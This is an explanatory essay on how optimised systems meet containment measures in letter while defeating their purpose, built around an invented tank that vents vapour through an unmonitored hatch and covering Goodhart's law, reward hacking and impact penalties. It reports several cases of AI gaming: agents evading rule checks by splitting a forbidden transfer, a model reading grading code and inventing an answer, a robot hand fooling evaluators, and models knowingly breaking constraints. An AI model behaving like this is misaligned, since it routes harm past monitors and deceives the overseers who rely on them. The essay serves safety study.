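# How optimised systems meet containment objectives in letter and defeat their purpose

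## Containment objectives, their measures and their purposes

A containment objective requires something to stay within stated bounds. That thing may be a substance, such as a toxic gas in a tank, or information, such as a patient's record used to train a language model. It may also be the effects of an AI agent, a program that takes actions on its own, when its operator wants to confine those effects to a test environment. Containment itself is hard to observe, so whoever sets the objective has to choose a number or test to judge it by, called the containment measure. The purpose of the objective is to prevent harm, such as a poisoned worker, an exposed secret or damage to a stranger's computer.

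People choose a measure because a good score usually means that the objective's purpose has been achieved. In some cases, however, a system can meet the objective as written while the harm it was meant to prevent still occurs. An optimised system, meaning one that training, search or planning has pushed towards a good score, is unusually likely to end up in one of these cases.

### A tank with one monitored vent

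In an invented case, a terminal stores a volatile, poisonous liquid in a large tank. Pumping liquid in pushes the vapour above it out through a vent pipe that holds a gas sensor. A program runs the pumps and valves. The operator wants to move as much liquid as possible, so the program earns a point for every tonne it moves. The operator also wants nobody in the yard to breathe the vapour, so the release recorded at the vent must stay under ten kilograms a day.

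After the program has trained on the live tank for some weeks, throughput is up by a third and the reading at the vent is six kilograms a day, which pleases the operator. But the program has settled on filling the tank fast with the vent valve half shut. This raises the pressure, and vapour leaves through a worn seal on the roof hatch, where there is no sensor. People in the yard now breathe more of it than before. The program had no data about the hatch, only numbers in which certain valve settings went with higher throughput and a low reading at the vent.

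Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, draw a similar distinction for machine learning in general, between the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the stand-in that the designer builds into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system does when running). The first two correspond to purpose and measure. Containment adds a difficulty, because success means that something does not happen. If a robot fails to carry a mug across a room, anyone can see the failure, but a low reading at the vent can come from either a tight tank or a leak elsewhere.

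The tank program is an agent in the sense used in reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. At each step the agent finds itself in some state (levels, pressures, valve positions) and takes some action. The reward is the number that training pushes up, here the tonnes moved. The cost is a second number, which training keeps low or under a limit, here the kilograms recorded at the vent. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state, and training adjusts the policy until reward is high and cost is within its limit. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives the usual formal version: a cost function *c* assigns a number to every pair of state *s* and action *a*, and a bound caps the accumulated total. If the sensor takes a reading every ten minutes, a day has 144 steps and the tank's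 limit is

c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … + c(s₁₄₄, a₁₄₄) ≤ 10 kg.

Vapour that leaves by the hatch adds nothing to any term. The inequality can hold with any amount of gas in the yard.

Research on constraints of this kind has tended to focus on flaws in the reward rather than in the constraint. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a badly written reward, but its method assumes that the constraints are well specified. That assumption fails in the tank example. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) reports a more hopeful case, in a simulated cleaning task on a small grid. An agent trained on a deliberately flawed reward found two separate ways to exploit it, and a cost aimed at those exploits removed them from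 the final policy. But the researchers could write that cost because they had already seen the exploits, whereas nobody at the terminal had thought about the hatch.

### Five decisions inside one limit

Every containment measure involves five decisions. Someone who writes "under ten kilograms a day at the vent" has made all five, perhaps noticing only one or two.

| Decision | At the tank | How letter and purpose part |
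|---|---|---|
| What counts as a crossing | Vapour that passes the vent sensor | Vapour that leaves by the hatch crosses nothing |
| What to compare it with | The vent's reading while the pumps stand idle; only the excess counts | If the idle reading creeps up, later releases look small |
| How to add crossings up | Kilograms, summed from midnight to midnight | Nine kilograms in one minute can poison a worker and leave the day under its limit |
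| What instrument detects them | A sensor that registers vapour only above a certain concentration | Vapour mixed with enough air passes as zero |
| When the instrument takes readings | Once every ten minutes | A short release between two readings leaves no record |

The first decision is difficult for AI agents because an agent can try to cross a boundary and fail. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, treats the chance of an escape at any one attempt as the chance that the agent tries something out of scope multiplied by the chance that the environment lets the attempt take effect. A measure that counts only effects will show no violations for an agent that repeatedly tries to cross a boundary, until an attempt succeeds. In 20 of the 22 incident reports that Bouke audited, the environment allowed an out-of-scope effect.

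An agent can exploit a reward or rule that applies to each item separately by splitting one item into several. Rudner and Toner retell the story of a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish for bringing litter to its handler. Because the handler rewarded each piece, the dolphin stowed the litter in a corner and tore off small pieces to bring. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), language-model agents faced a transfer that the rules forbade. In several runs, they split it into smaller actions that the rules allowed, and no rule applied to the total.

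The measure can be a person's judgement. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of checked anecdotes from machine learning, describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. They saw it from only one camera angle, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers had to add visual depth cues to make the judgements meaningful again.

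### Breach, failure and compliance that defeats the purpose

Suppose the program pumps so hard that its own forecast puts the day's release above ten kilograms, and it continues because the points for extra tonnes outweigh the penalty. The vent records fourteen kilograms. This is an open breach, which anyone who reads the log can find. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which advanced models recognised that they were violating a constraint and proceeded anyway. It groups such cases with those in which an agent follows the letter of a request but violates its spirit, because the stated goal is nominally met in both. For containment, the two are better kept apart, because in an open breach the measure correctly records that the limit was exceeded.

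The measure also works when the program tries to contain the vapour and fails. If a valve sticks, the vent still records fourteen kilograms, even though the program does everything it can to keep the vapour in. The log may look identical to that of the open breach, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what the program could have done instead. The two failures need different repairs, a better valve for the first and a heavier penalty or a hard stop for the breach.

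The hatch is a case of compliance that defeats the purpose. The vent records six kilograms, no alarm sounds, and neither repair would help. A heavier penalty at the vent would, if anything, make the program more likely to use the hatch. Finding the problem requires a second source of information. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) provide one in a set of small test environments, where they score each agent on a performance function that the agent never receives. If this hidden function agrees with the visible reward and the agent still does badly, they call it a robustness problem, which is roughly honest failure. If the two functions differ, they call it a specification problem. A held-out measure is one used to judge a system but never to train or select it. At the tank, a few sensors around the yard would be enough, provided that their readings never enter the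 program's training.

Published tests often blur these outcomes. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agent safety from January 2025 to September 2026 and found that 79 did not distinguish running out of attempts from failure. Only 26 treated a safe stop, in which the agent declares the task infeasible or hands it to a person, as a separate outcome. An agent that halts at the limit can therefore get the same mark as one that keeps making mistakes until its time runs out. Bouke's own scheme is a clear improvement because it sorts finished runs into approved completion, safe stopping and scope escape, but it relies on the operator or the environment to define the scope. If the operator defines the scope as the vent limit, the tank program's run counts as an approved completion.

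A single act can also be empty compliance with one limit and a breach of another, so classifying it requires naming the limit. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a sales job with a quota that valid sales could not fill. A model that logs an invalid sale to reach the quota meets it in letter but breaks the rule about which sales count.

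### Two senses of "optimised"

In one sense, a system is optimised when an outside process has favoured versions that score well. Training does this by making many small adjustments to a model's internal numbers in the direction that improves the score. An engineer who tries a thousand controllers and installs the best one does the same thing more crudely. The tank program is optimised in this way, and it need not represent the vent limit or the reason for it. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2021 contest in the dungeon game *NetHack*, where many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters and made no progress towards the end of the game. They write that the agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable".

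In the other sense, the system itself works out which actions will score well. This is planning, and language models that reason in text before they act can do it with a measure they have never seen. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, a batch of tasks in which the description file for one task was empty. The model opened the grading code, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and wrote a summary of an article that did not exist.

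Trial and error can exploit only what comes up during training, so vapour had to leak from the hatch at least once before the policy could learn to exploit the leak. A planner with the tank's drawings could find the hatch on its first day. Many current systems are optimised in both senses, because reward-based training produced the model that now plans. Such training appears to make gaming more frequent.

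Neither sense requires ill intent. The agents that split up the forbidden transfer had an ordinary task and no instruction to evade anything. *The Troy Moment* (2026) identifies persistence as a central precursor, because an agent that keeps optimising after it runs out of legitimate options can slide from normal work into searching for loopholes. A planner at the tank is in that position if it has five hundred tonnes to move and the vent's total has already reached nine kilograms by noon. Some systems may have something worth calling a motive to deceive, but the leak at the tank doesn't require one, so an operator who finds no bad motives has learned little about whether the yard has leaks.

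### Where the terms come from

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by the quantity of money, and each country tended to pick the monetary total that had so far moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the totals that the banks had targeted. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, called the British experience after a change of system in 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984).

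At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart remarked that a regularity economists have found in their statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This is Goodhart's law. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, he describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) quotes a stronger version from his 1984 book, in which the regularity "will collapse". The 1975 wording fits the tank better, because the vent sensor still measures fairly accurately what passes through the vent.

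Most people now know Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 article *‘Improving ratings’* dealt with the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is broader than Goodhart's remark, which concerned a correlation between two economic quantities, and it doesn't specify how fast or how far a measure degrades, which takes some mathematics to work out. It also omits Goodhart's own point that authorities who have set a target like to show that they have met it, and may hold back when they notice that those they regulate are manipulating the result. Similarly, an operator whose log shows six kilograms and whose throughput has risen by a third has little reason to send anyone up to the roof.

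In machine learning, "specification gaming" is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, posted a list of examples in April 2018, and by 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had around sixty. Many authors call the same thing reward hacking, though some reserve that name for exploits that arise during training.

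In a classic case from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, *CoastRunners*, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead learned to circle in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

Krakovna and colleagues attribute such cases to the task specification rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. Often the specification omits a detail the designer never thought of, such as the hatch. They add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution of this kind, where a poorer one would miss it and stay closer to what the designer intended.

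## Why optimisation widens the gap between a measure and its purpose

A search that compares more plans finds plans with better scores. Some of these score well only because of errors in the measure. Suppose the tank's operator has cut the limit at the vent to 5 kilograms a day, and the program can run the pumps in three ways.

| Plan | Throughput (hundreds of tonnes a day) | Recorded release (kg a day) | True release (kg a day) |
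|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 12 |

Under plan C, most of the vapour leaves through the roof hatch, bypassing the sensor. A search that finds only A and B rejects B for breaking the limit and picks A, as the operator would want. A wider search with the same sensor and limit also finds C, which moves the most liquid with the lowest reading, and picks it. The recorded release falls from 4 kilograms to 1, while the true release rises from 4 to 12.

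The same figures show why a heavier penalty backfires. If the operator replaces the limit with a charge of *p* points per recorded kilogram, plan A scores 6 − 4*p* and plan C scores 10 − *p*. C leads by 4 + 3*p*, so raising the charge widens its lead.

The rarer plans like C are, the longer a search takes to find one. If one plan in a thousand lets vapour past the sensor and the search draws plans at random, ten draws have about a 1 percent chance of including such a plan. A thousand draws have a 63 percent chance, and ten thousand make it practically certain. Training can find one much faster than random drawing, because it moves towards whatever has scored well so far.

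### What a good reading predicts

Ordinary measurement error has a milder version of the same effect. Let *G* be the true reduction in release that a plan achieves, compared with the average plan, and let *M* be the recorded reduction. The two differ by an error ξ, so that *M* = *G* + ξ. Suppose *G* and ξ are independent and both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. An unusually good reading then probably owes something to a real reduction and something to luck. For a recorded reduction of *m*, the expected true reduction is

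E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(ξ)),

where the variance, var, measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. With equal variances the fraction is one half, so a plan that appears to save 6 kilograms can be expected to save 3. The plan with the best reading is still the best choice, as Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) points out. The operator should just expect half the improvement in the log.

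Independence is a poor assumption at the tank, because hiding vapour is one way to get a good reading. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse the case where the true value and the error are normally distributed but correlated. The fraction becomes (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*), where *a* is the variance of the true value, *b* that of the error, and *c* their covariance, which is negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. They prove that if *a* is larger than *b*, pushing the recorded value up keeps raising the true value. In this outcome, which they call benign, the correlation between the two still shrinks towards zero among the highest-scoring plans, so the recorded value becomes less useful for ranking them even as they improve.

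If *b* is larger than *a*, the fraction can be negative. For example, if *a* = 1, *b* = 9 and *c* = −2, the fraction is −1/6, and a recorded saving of 6 kilograms predicts a true increase of 1 kilogram. These values describe a tank where plans differ mainly in which way the vapour leaves, and where the plans that hide more also release more. Every quantity in this calculation follows a bell curve, so a measure can mislead this badly without any outliers.

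### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors practically never happen under a normal distribution, but under a heavy-tailed one they occasionally do. Under a power law, the standard example, doubling the size of an error divides its probability by a fixed number, say four, however large the error already is. If true savings have a light tail and errors a heavy one, a very high reading is almost certainly the result of error, because real savings that large hardly exist. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found only a very weak Goodhart effect for normal errors. When the error followed a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, they found a negative correlation between the measure and the goal among the highest readings.

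Majka and El-Mhamdi divide the bad outcomes into weak Goodhart, where the true value stays below some ceiling short of its maximum however strongly the score is optimised, and strong Goodhart, where it falls to its minimum. In their example of strong Goodhart, the true value averages 1 and cannot drop below 0, the error has a heavy tail, and large errors tend to accompany small true values. Among plans whose score exceeds *m* times the smallest possible error, the expected true value is roughly 1/*m*^(*b*−1), where *b* now stands for how quickly the tail thins out. At *m* = 10, this is about 0.01 for *b* = 3 and 0.001 for *b* = 4.

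In this example the thinner tail does more damage, whereas it would do less if errors were independent of the goal. A very large error requires a true value close to zero, and the thinner the tail, the closer to zero the true value must be. How the error relates to the purpose can therefore matter as much as how large errors get. In containment, this relation is inherently unfavourable whenever a system can move a release from a monitored exit to an unmonitored one.

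These results describe what happens as the threshold for a good score rises without limit. In practice, a tank cannot release more vapour than it holds, and a search eventually stops. The theorems give the direction in which more optimisation pushes a system, but an operator has to measure how far a particular system has already gone.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure in which optimisation breaks the link between a measure and a goal.

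Regressional failure is the shrinkage in the formula above, which occurs because selecting for good readings also selects for lucky errors. It affects every inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest kind of failure to handle, since anyone who knows the size of the error can correct for it.

In extremal failure, optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds what the gauge was designed for. A vent sensor with a maximum reading would also read too low above that concentration, and a program might learn to release vapour in short, dense bursts. Even when the instrument works, the operator's model can be too simple. If an operator estimates the release from the tank's pressure, using a straight line fitted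 to data from quiet days, the estimate may be badly wrong at pressures above any reached on those days. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply.

Causal failure comes from manipulating a measure that was informative while people only watched it. On ordinary days, a low reading at the vent means that little vapour is escaping, but half shutting the valve lowers the reading without reducing the vapour. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests testing for this failure by checking whether it disappears when one selects cases that already have good readings instead of producing those readings. An operator who searched last year's logs for the days with the lowest readings would probably find days on which the tank leaked little, whereas a program that has to produce low readings will half shut the valve.

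Adversarial failure involves a second agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the story, perhaps a legend, that a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed the snakes. In their model of this case, the agent finds a cause that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose the measure, and changes it. The hatch case closely fits this model, because the seal had hardly leaked before the program raised the pressure. But the program is not hostile to the operator, and Manheim and Garrabrant also class the cobra case as causal failure. The adversarial class is the weakest part of the scheme. In a reply to *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, Manheim writes that he and Garrabrant had said this, and that the class needs further work.

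The classification is still useful for choosing repairs. A more precise sensor at the vent reduces regressional error and does nothing about the hatch.

The kinds of failure that matter also change as systems improve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned score, predicted that causal failures would look like regressional ones in its experiments. It predicted no adversarial failures, because the models of the time were too weak to manipulate their score, and warned that its results might not hold once models could. By early 2025, models were becoming able to do so, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and its grading code.

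### When nobody can game a proxy

A proxy is a stand-in that a designer optimises in place of the true goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for conditions under which no amount of optimisation could turn a proxy against its goal. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

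J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under the two rewards. In other words, the proxy prefers one policy and the true reward the other. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

Their main theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, with every state reachable, and rewards that depend only on the current step. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an open set, meaning it includes some policy and every other policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. Under these conditions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

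This happens because a policy's expected total reward is a sum, over all pairs of state and action, of the reward for that pair times how often the policy visits it, with later visits discounted. The total is therefore linear in the visits, so each reward function is like a uniform slope. If two reward functions slope in different directions, some small change in the visits raises one total and lowers the other, and an open set of policies always has room for that change. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't help, because those sets contain open sets too.

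The result is more hopeful for a finite list of policies, where there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small condition missing from the original, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a robot that cleans some rooms and not others, and the same arithmetic applies to leaks. Suppose a tank can leak at three points, and each leaks either one kilogram a day or nothing. With sensors at two of the points, a plan with lower recorded leakage never releases more in total, because the recorded amounts differ by at least one kilogram a day and the unmonitored point can offset at most one. This no longer holds with a single sensor. If a plan leaks only at the monitored point, the sensor records one kilogram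 a day and the tank releases one. If a plan leaks only at the other two points, the sensor records nothing and the tank releases two.

If the program can act at random, even the two sensors are not enough. Leaking at a monitored point on half of all days releases an average of half a kilogram a day, all of it recorded. Leaking every day at the unmonitored point releases one kilogram a day, but the record shows zero. Reinforcement learning policies often assign probabilities to actions, so the discouraging theorem usually applies.

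Skalse and colleagues stress, however, that a hackable measure will not necessarily be hacked, because training may never move from the better policy to the worse one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which proposes a different definition of reward hacking, calls their definition clearly too restrictive. There is also reason for caution in applying it to containment, because it treats overcounting and undercounting alike, while a release limit needs protection only against undercounting. Overcounting reduces the operator's throughput but does not cause a harmful release. If the recorded release is never below the true release, any plan that keeps the recorded release within the limit also keeps the true release within it, even if the measure ranks many plans in the wrong order.

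### A bound on the damage

A proxy that ranks plans wrongly can still do little harm if it is close to the true value for every plan. Suppose the recorded and true releases differ by at most *e* on every available plan, and the search picks the plan with the lowest recorded release. Let *t* be the lowest true release that any plan achieves. The plan that achieves it has a recorded release of at most *t* + *e*. The chosen plan's recorded release is no higher than that, and its true release exceeds its recorded release by at most *e*, so its true release is at most *t* + 2*e*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the same proof for a system that maximises a score. If the true release must stay at or under a fixed limit of 5, it is enough to set the recorded limit at 5 − *e*.

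This argument depends on the words "every available plan". An operator who tests only plans A and B finds no error and may conclude that *e* is zero. But the error is 11 kilograms on plan C, which the wider search selects. An error like this is also hard to see in an average. If one plan in a thousand is like C and the sensor is exact on all the others, the average error is 11 grams.

More testing of the same sort helps only slowly. If the operator tries 300 plans at random and the sensor is right every time, the operator can conclude, at the usual 95 percent confidence, only that fewer than about one plan in a hundred gets past it. A search through ten thousand plans could still include about a hundred that do, and it would favour them. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the policies that optimisation reaches. They add that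 the guarantee covers only the quantity the evaluation measures, so a bound on the day's total in kilograms does not cover a one-minute peak.

Operators often train a program in a simulator, which adds another source of error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a counterpart of Skalse's theorem for this situation. Over any set of policies that contains an open set, if a simulator doesn't rate all policies equally and its ranking differs from the true one, it ranks some pair in the wrong order. The paper also bounds how large such a reversal can be, and for a given simulator error the bound grows sharply as the program plans further ahead. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 points, the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most one in a thousand, and the program plans about 144 steps ahead, one for each of the day's sensor readings. The simulator can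 then rate one policy up to 18 points above another that is really up to 18 points better, out of a possible 144. Over ten steps, the figure is below a tenth of a point.

### Adding prohibitions one by one

An operator who discovers plan C will forbid it, perhaps by requiring the vent valve to stay at least half open. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that such prohibitions tend to fail one after another. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates the argument with an AI system built to make people happy. When the system starts planning to give people heroin, the programmers add a penalty for that. It moves on to cocaine, then to research on a new drug, then to paying humans to administer heroin, and later to advertising that persuades people to take it willingly. After each patch, the system behaves well until a new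 capability gives it an option just outside the prohibition. Plans similar to the forbidden one often score well for the same reason it did. At the tank, the plan most similar to plan C might be to keep the valve 51 percent open and pump a little faster.

According to the Arbital entry, this applies only when the system searches for whatever leads to its goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours of a forbidden plan, and the designers cannot define exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition because the board has only nine squares, so a ban on the centre leaves no similar move to exploit. Chess fails the third because, although nobody can list all the good moves, the rules define winning exactly and designers don't need patches. For richer domains, the entry recommends a list of permitted strategies over a list of forbidden ones.

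A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the real example of Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, after a rule change blocked its strategy, Eurisko found a close neighbour of it. As a solution, the post proposes that after bans on breaking white, blue and red vases, a system might infer the general rule and leave all vases alone, though the post's author later backed away from this idea. Another commenter objects that this works only if the intended rule is also the simplest one that fits the examples. The tank doesn't meet that condition, because all the data come from the vent, so "keep the vent reading low" fits them at least as well as "keep the vapour in" and is simpler.

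There is a good case that adding constraints can lower the chance of disaster, though Yudkowsky's story also assumes that the chance stays high however many the designers add. Each constraint can make the remaining loopholes harder to exploit. The designers can leave some loopholes open if exploiting them is harder than doing the job the ordinary way, or too hard for the system altogether. Much of this difficulty comes from bounded goals. A system that has to make no more than a million paperclips within a year, on a small budget and without causing a single death, gains very little by seizing control of the world's factories and could hardly do so in time without someone dying. On this view, patching a goal is ordinary debugging. The argument covers only what the goal says, and leaves open whether training produces a system that pursues it.

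If the operator stops rewarding throughput above 600 tonnes a day, plan C loses its advantage and ties with plan A, since both reach the target and keep the recorded limit. But if the program gets even slight credit for a lower vent reading, it still picks C. If the target is 700 tonnes, only B and C reach it, and B breaks the limit, so the program picks C. A bounded goal therefore protects the yard only if an honest plan can reach it and something other than the vent reading breaks the tie. A time limit of a day doesn't help, because the hatch leaks within minutes.

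Which side is right depends on whether defeating the purpose is harder than fulfilling it. Taking over the world is very hard, so extra constraints may well put it out of a system's reach. Letting gas past a sensor is often easier than holding it in, so constraints on the measure can steer the program towards the leak. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore stronger for containment, except where someone can list every exit, as with the squares in noughts and crosses. A commenter on the Arbital entry replies that sensible people will never build a system that maximises something and rules out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because the design is plainly hopeless. But a program that maximises throughput under a cost limit, with a new cost term for each exploit discovered, is close to that design.

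### The argument for a limit on optimisation

Searching less is one way to limit the danger of a flawed measure. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. They reason that training never yields a system that fully satisfies its objective, because model capacity and data are finite and training stops short of the optimum. The objective also never fully captures what the developers want. The tail results imply that such gaps can be harmless or disastrous, depending on how the error's tail compares with the goal's. Since nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can know the tails or say in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. They conclude that strong Goodhart is a "plausible default" and that developers should stop optimising before they reach it, for example by ending training early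 or restricting the model's capacity.

The premises about imperfect training and imperfect objectives are sound, but the step from unknown tails to a bad default is weaker. Maier and colleagues support it by arguing that the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the objective leaves free. But they acknowledge that the tail results hold for specific families of distributions, and those results concern a limit that no actual training run reaches. Imperfect training even weakens the argument somewhat, because a system that falls short of its objective is also further from the extremes where the measure fails. And if nobody can locate the breaking point, developers cannot use the argument to decide where to stop. Any limit they choose might come too late, or so early that it sacrifices useful performance unnecessarily.

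An operator who cannot predict when to stop training may still notice when that point arrives, provided the true goal can be expressed as something to measure. This is possible for a toxic gas. Sensors around the yard measure directly whether gas is escaping, and the operator would know to stop if their readings rose during training. It is much harder for an AI agent whose effects spread through other people's computers and decisions, because nobody has a complete list of the places to put a sensor.

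## Penalties on the side effects of an AI agent

An impact penalty takes points from an agent for any large change it makes to the world. Designers hope this will cover the harmful changes without their having to list each thing the agent must leave alone. A robot trained this way should walk round a vase even if nobody mentioned vases.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the agent's objective as

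U = u − μR,

where *u* is the score for the task, *R* measures the agent's impact and μ sets how much impact matters. To stop a very powerful AI from taking over the world to make paperclips, they wanted *u* to have a maximum that is fairly easy to approach, and *R* to have none, so that no gain on the task could pay for an enormous impact.

Measuring impact requires something to compare the world with, and Armstrong and Levinstein chose the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. The two worlds can't match in every detail, because running any machine moves atoms and the weather amplifies tiny differences. So they compare a long list of coarse facts, perhaps billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If *V* is a possible set of values for the whole list and *X* is the event that the AI comes on, one version of the penalty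 is

R = max over V of | P(V | X) − P(V | not X) |.

The AI estimates these probabilities itself. If the breakfast it cooks happens to swing a very close election, that shouldn't count as impact, because nobody could have predicted which way the vote would go. With enough facts on the list, it should be hard for an AI to gain much power without changing some of them.

Reinforcement learning needs a penalty that an agent can compute at every step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent, for action *a* in state *s* at time *t*,

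r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where *r* is the task reward, *s′* is the baseline (the state with which the penalty compares the actual one), *d* measures the deviation between the two, and β plays the part of μ. They prefer a penalty to a strict limit because some tasks need irreversible steps. A rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid an omelette, since nobody can unbreak an egg. With a penalty, a large reward for the omelette can outweigh the broken eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase can't outweigh the vase. But a large enough reward can then outweigh any damage at all, which is why Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a ceiling on *u*.

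### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began, *s*₀. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action.

After the tank program has run for a month, a penalty with the starting-state baseline compares the terminal today with the terminal a month ago, so it also covers changes caused by rain and rust. The inaction baseline is the terminal as it would be today if its pumps had stood idle all month. The stepwise inaction baseline is the terminal as it would be if the program had skipped only its latest ten-minute adjustment, so it includes the effects of everything the program did earlier.

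### Three measures of deviation

All three of the measures that Krakovna and colleagues tested depend on what the agent could still do. Let Reach(x; y) say how easily it can get from state *x* to state *y*:

Reach(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ],

where *N* is the number of steps the journey takes and γ is a discount of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state exactly ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach has 0. With γ = 1, the measure is undiscounted, and only the chance of getting there at all matters.

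Unreachability is the difficulty of getting from the actual state *s* to the baseline *s′*:

d(s; s′) = 1 − Reach(s; s′).

Relative reachability looks at every state *x* in the set *S* of possible states, and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(Reach(s′; x) − Reach(s; x), 0).

Attainable utility replaces states with a set of *n* auxiliary reward functions, which are goals other than the agent's own. If *V*ᵢ(*s*) is the most that the agent could earn from state *s* by pursuing auxiliary goal *i*, then

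d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|.

Because the measure uses the absolute value, it also penalises an agent for becoming more capable, which discourages it from gaining power. Relative reachability penalises only losses. A designer can make either choice with either measure, and Krakovna and colleagues tested both versions of each.

If an agent in a room of vases can break them but not mend them, and γ is 1, the unreachability penalty is 1 whether it breaks one vase or a hundred, because it can't return to the baseline in either case. Relative reachability increases the penalty with each vase broken. Each break halves the number of arrangements the agent can still bring about, so the penalty for breaking *k* vases is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The first vase adds 0.5 and the second adds 0.25. The tenth adds less than 0.001, so an agent that has already broken nine has little reason to spare the next. Krakovna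 and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from people, which could correct this.

### Sushi, a vase and a box

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure in small gridworlds, each built to bring out one kind of bad behaviour. They scaled the results so that 1 represents the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

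In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a diner. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and two routes are equally short, one of which takes the dish off the belt. With the starting-state baseline, the agent loses points if the diner eats the dish, because states that contain the dish can then no longer be reached. The agent therefore removes the dish to avoid the penalty. Because of this interference, relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Unreachability passed, but only because the starting state is out of reach whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's behaviour.

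In Vase, the belt carries a vase that will fall and break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The inaction baseline compares the result with a world where the vase has broken, so an agent that saved the vase is penalised for the difference at every remaining step. Once it has earned the points, it can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Stepwise inaction prevents this because it penalises the agent for moving the vase only once, at the step when it earns the reward. After that, the rescued vase is part of the baseline.

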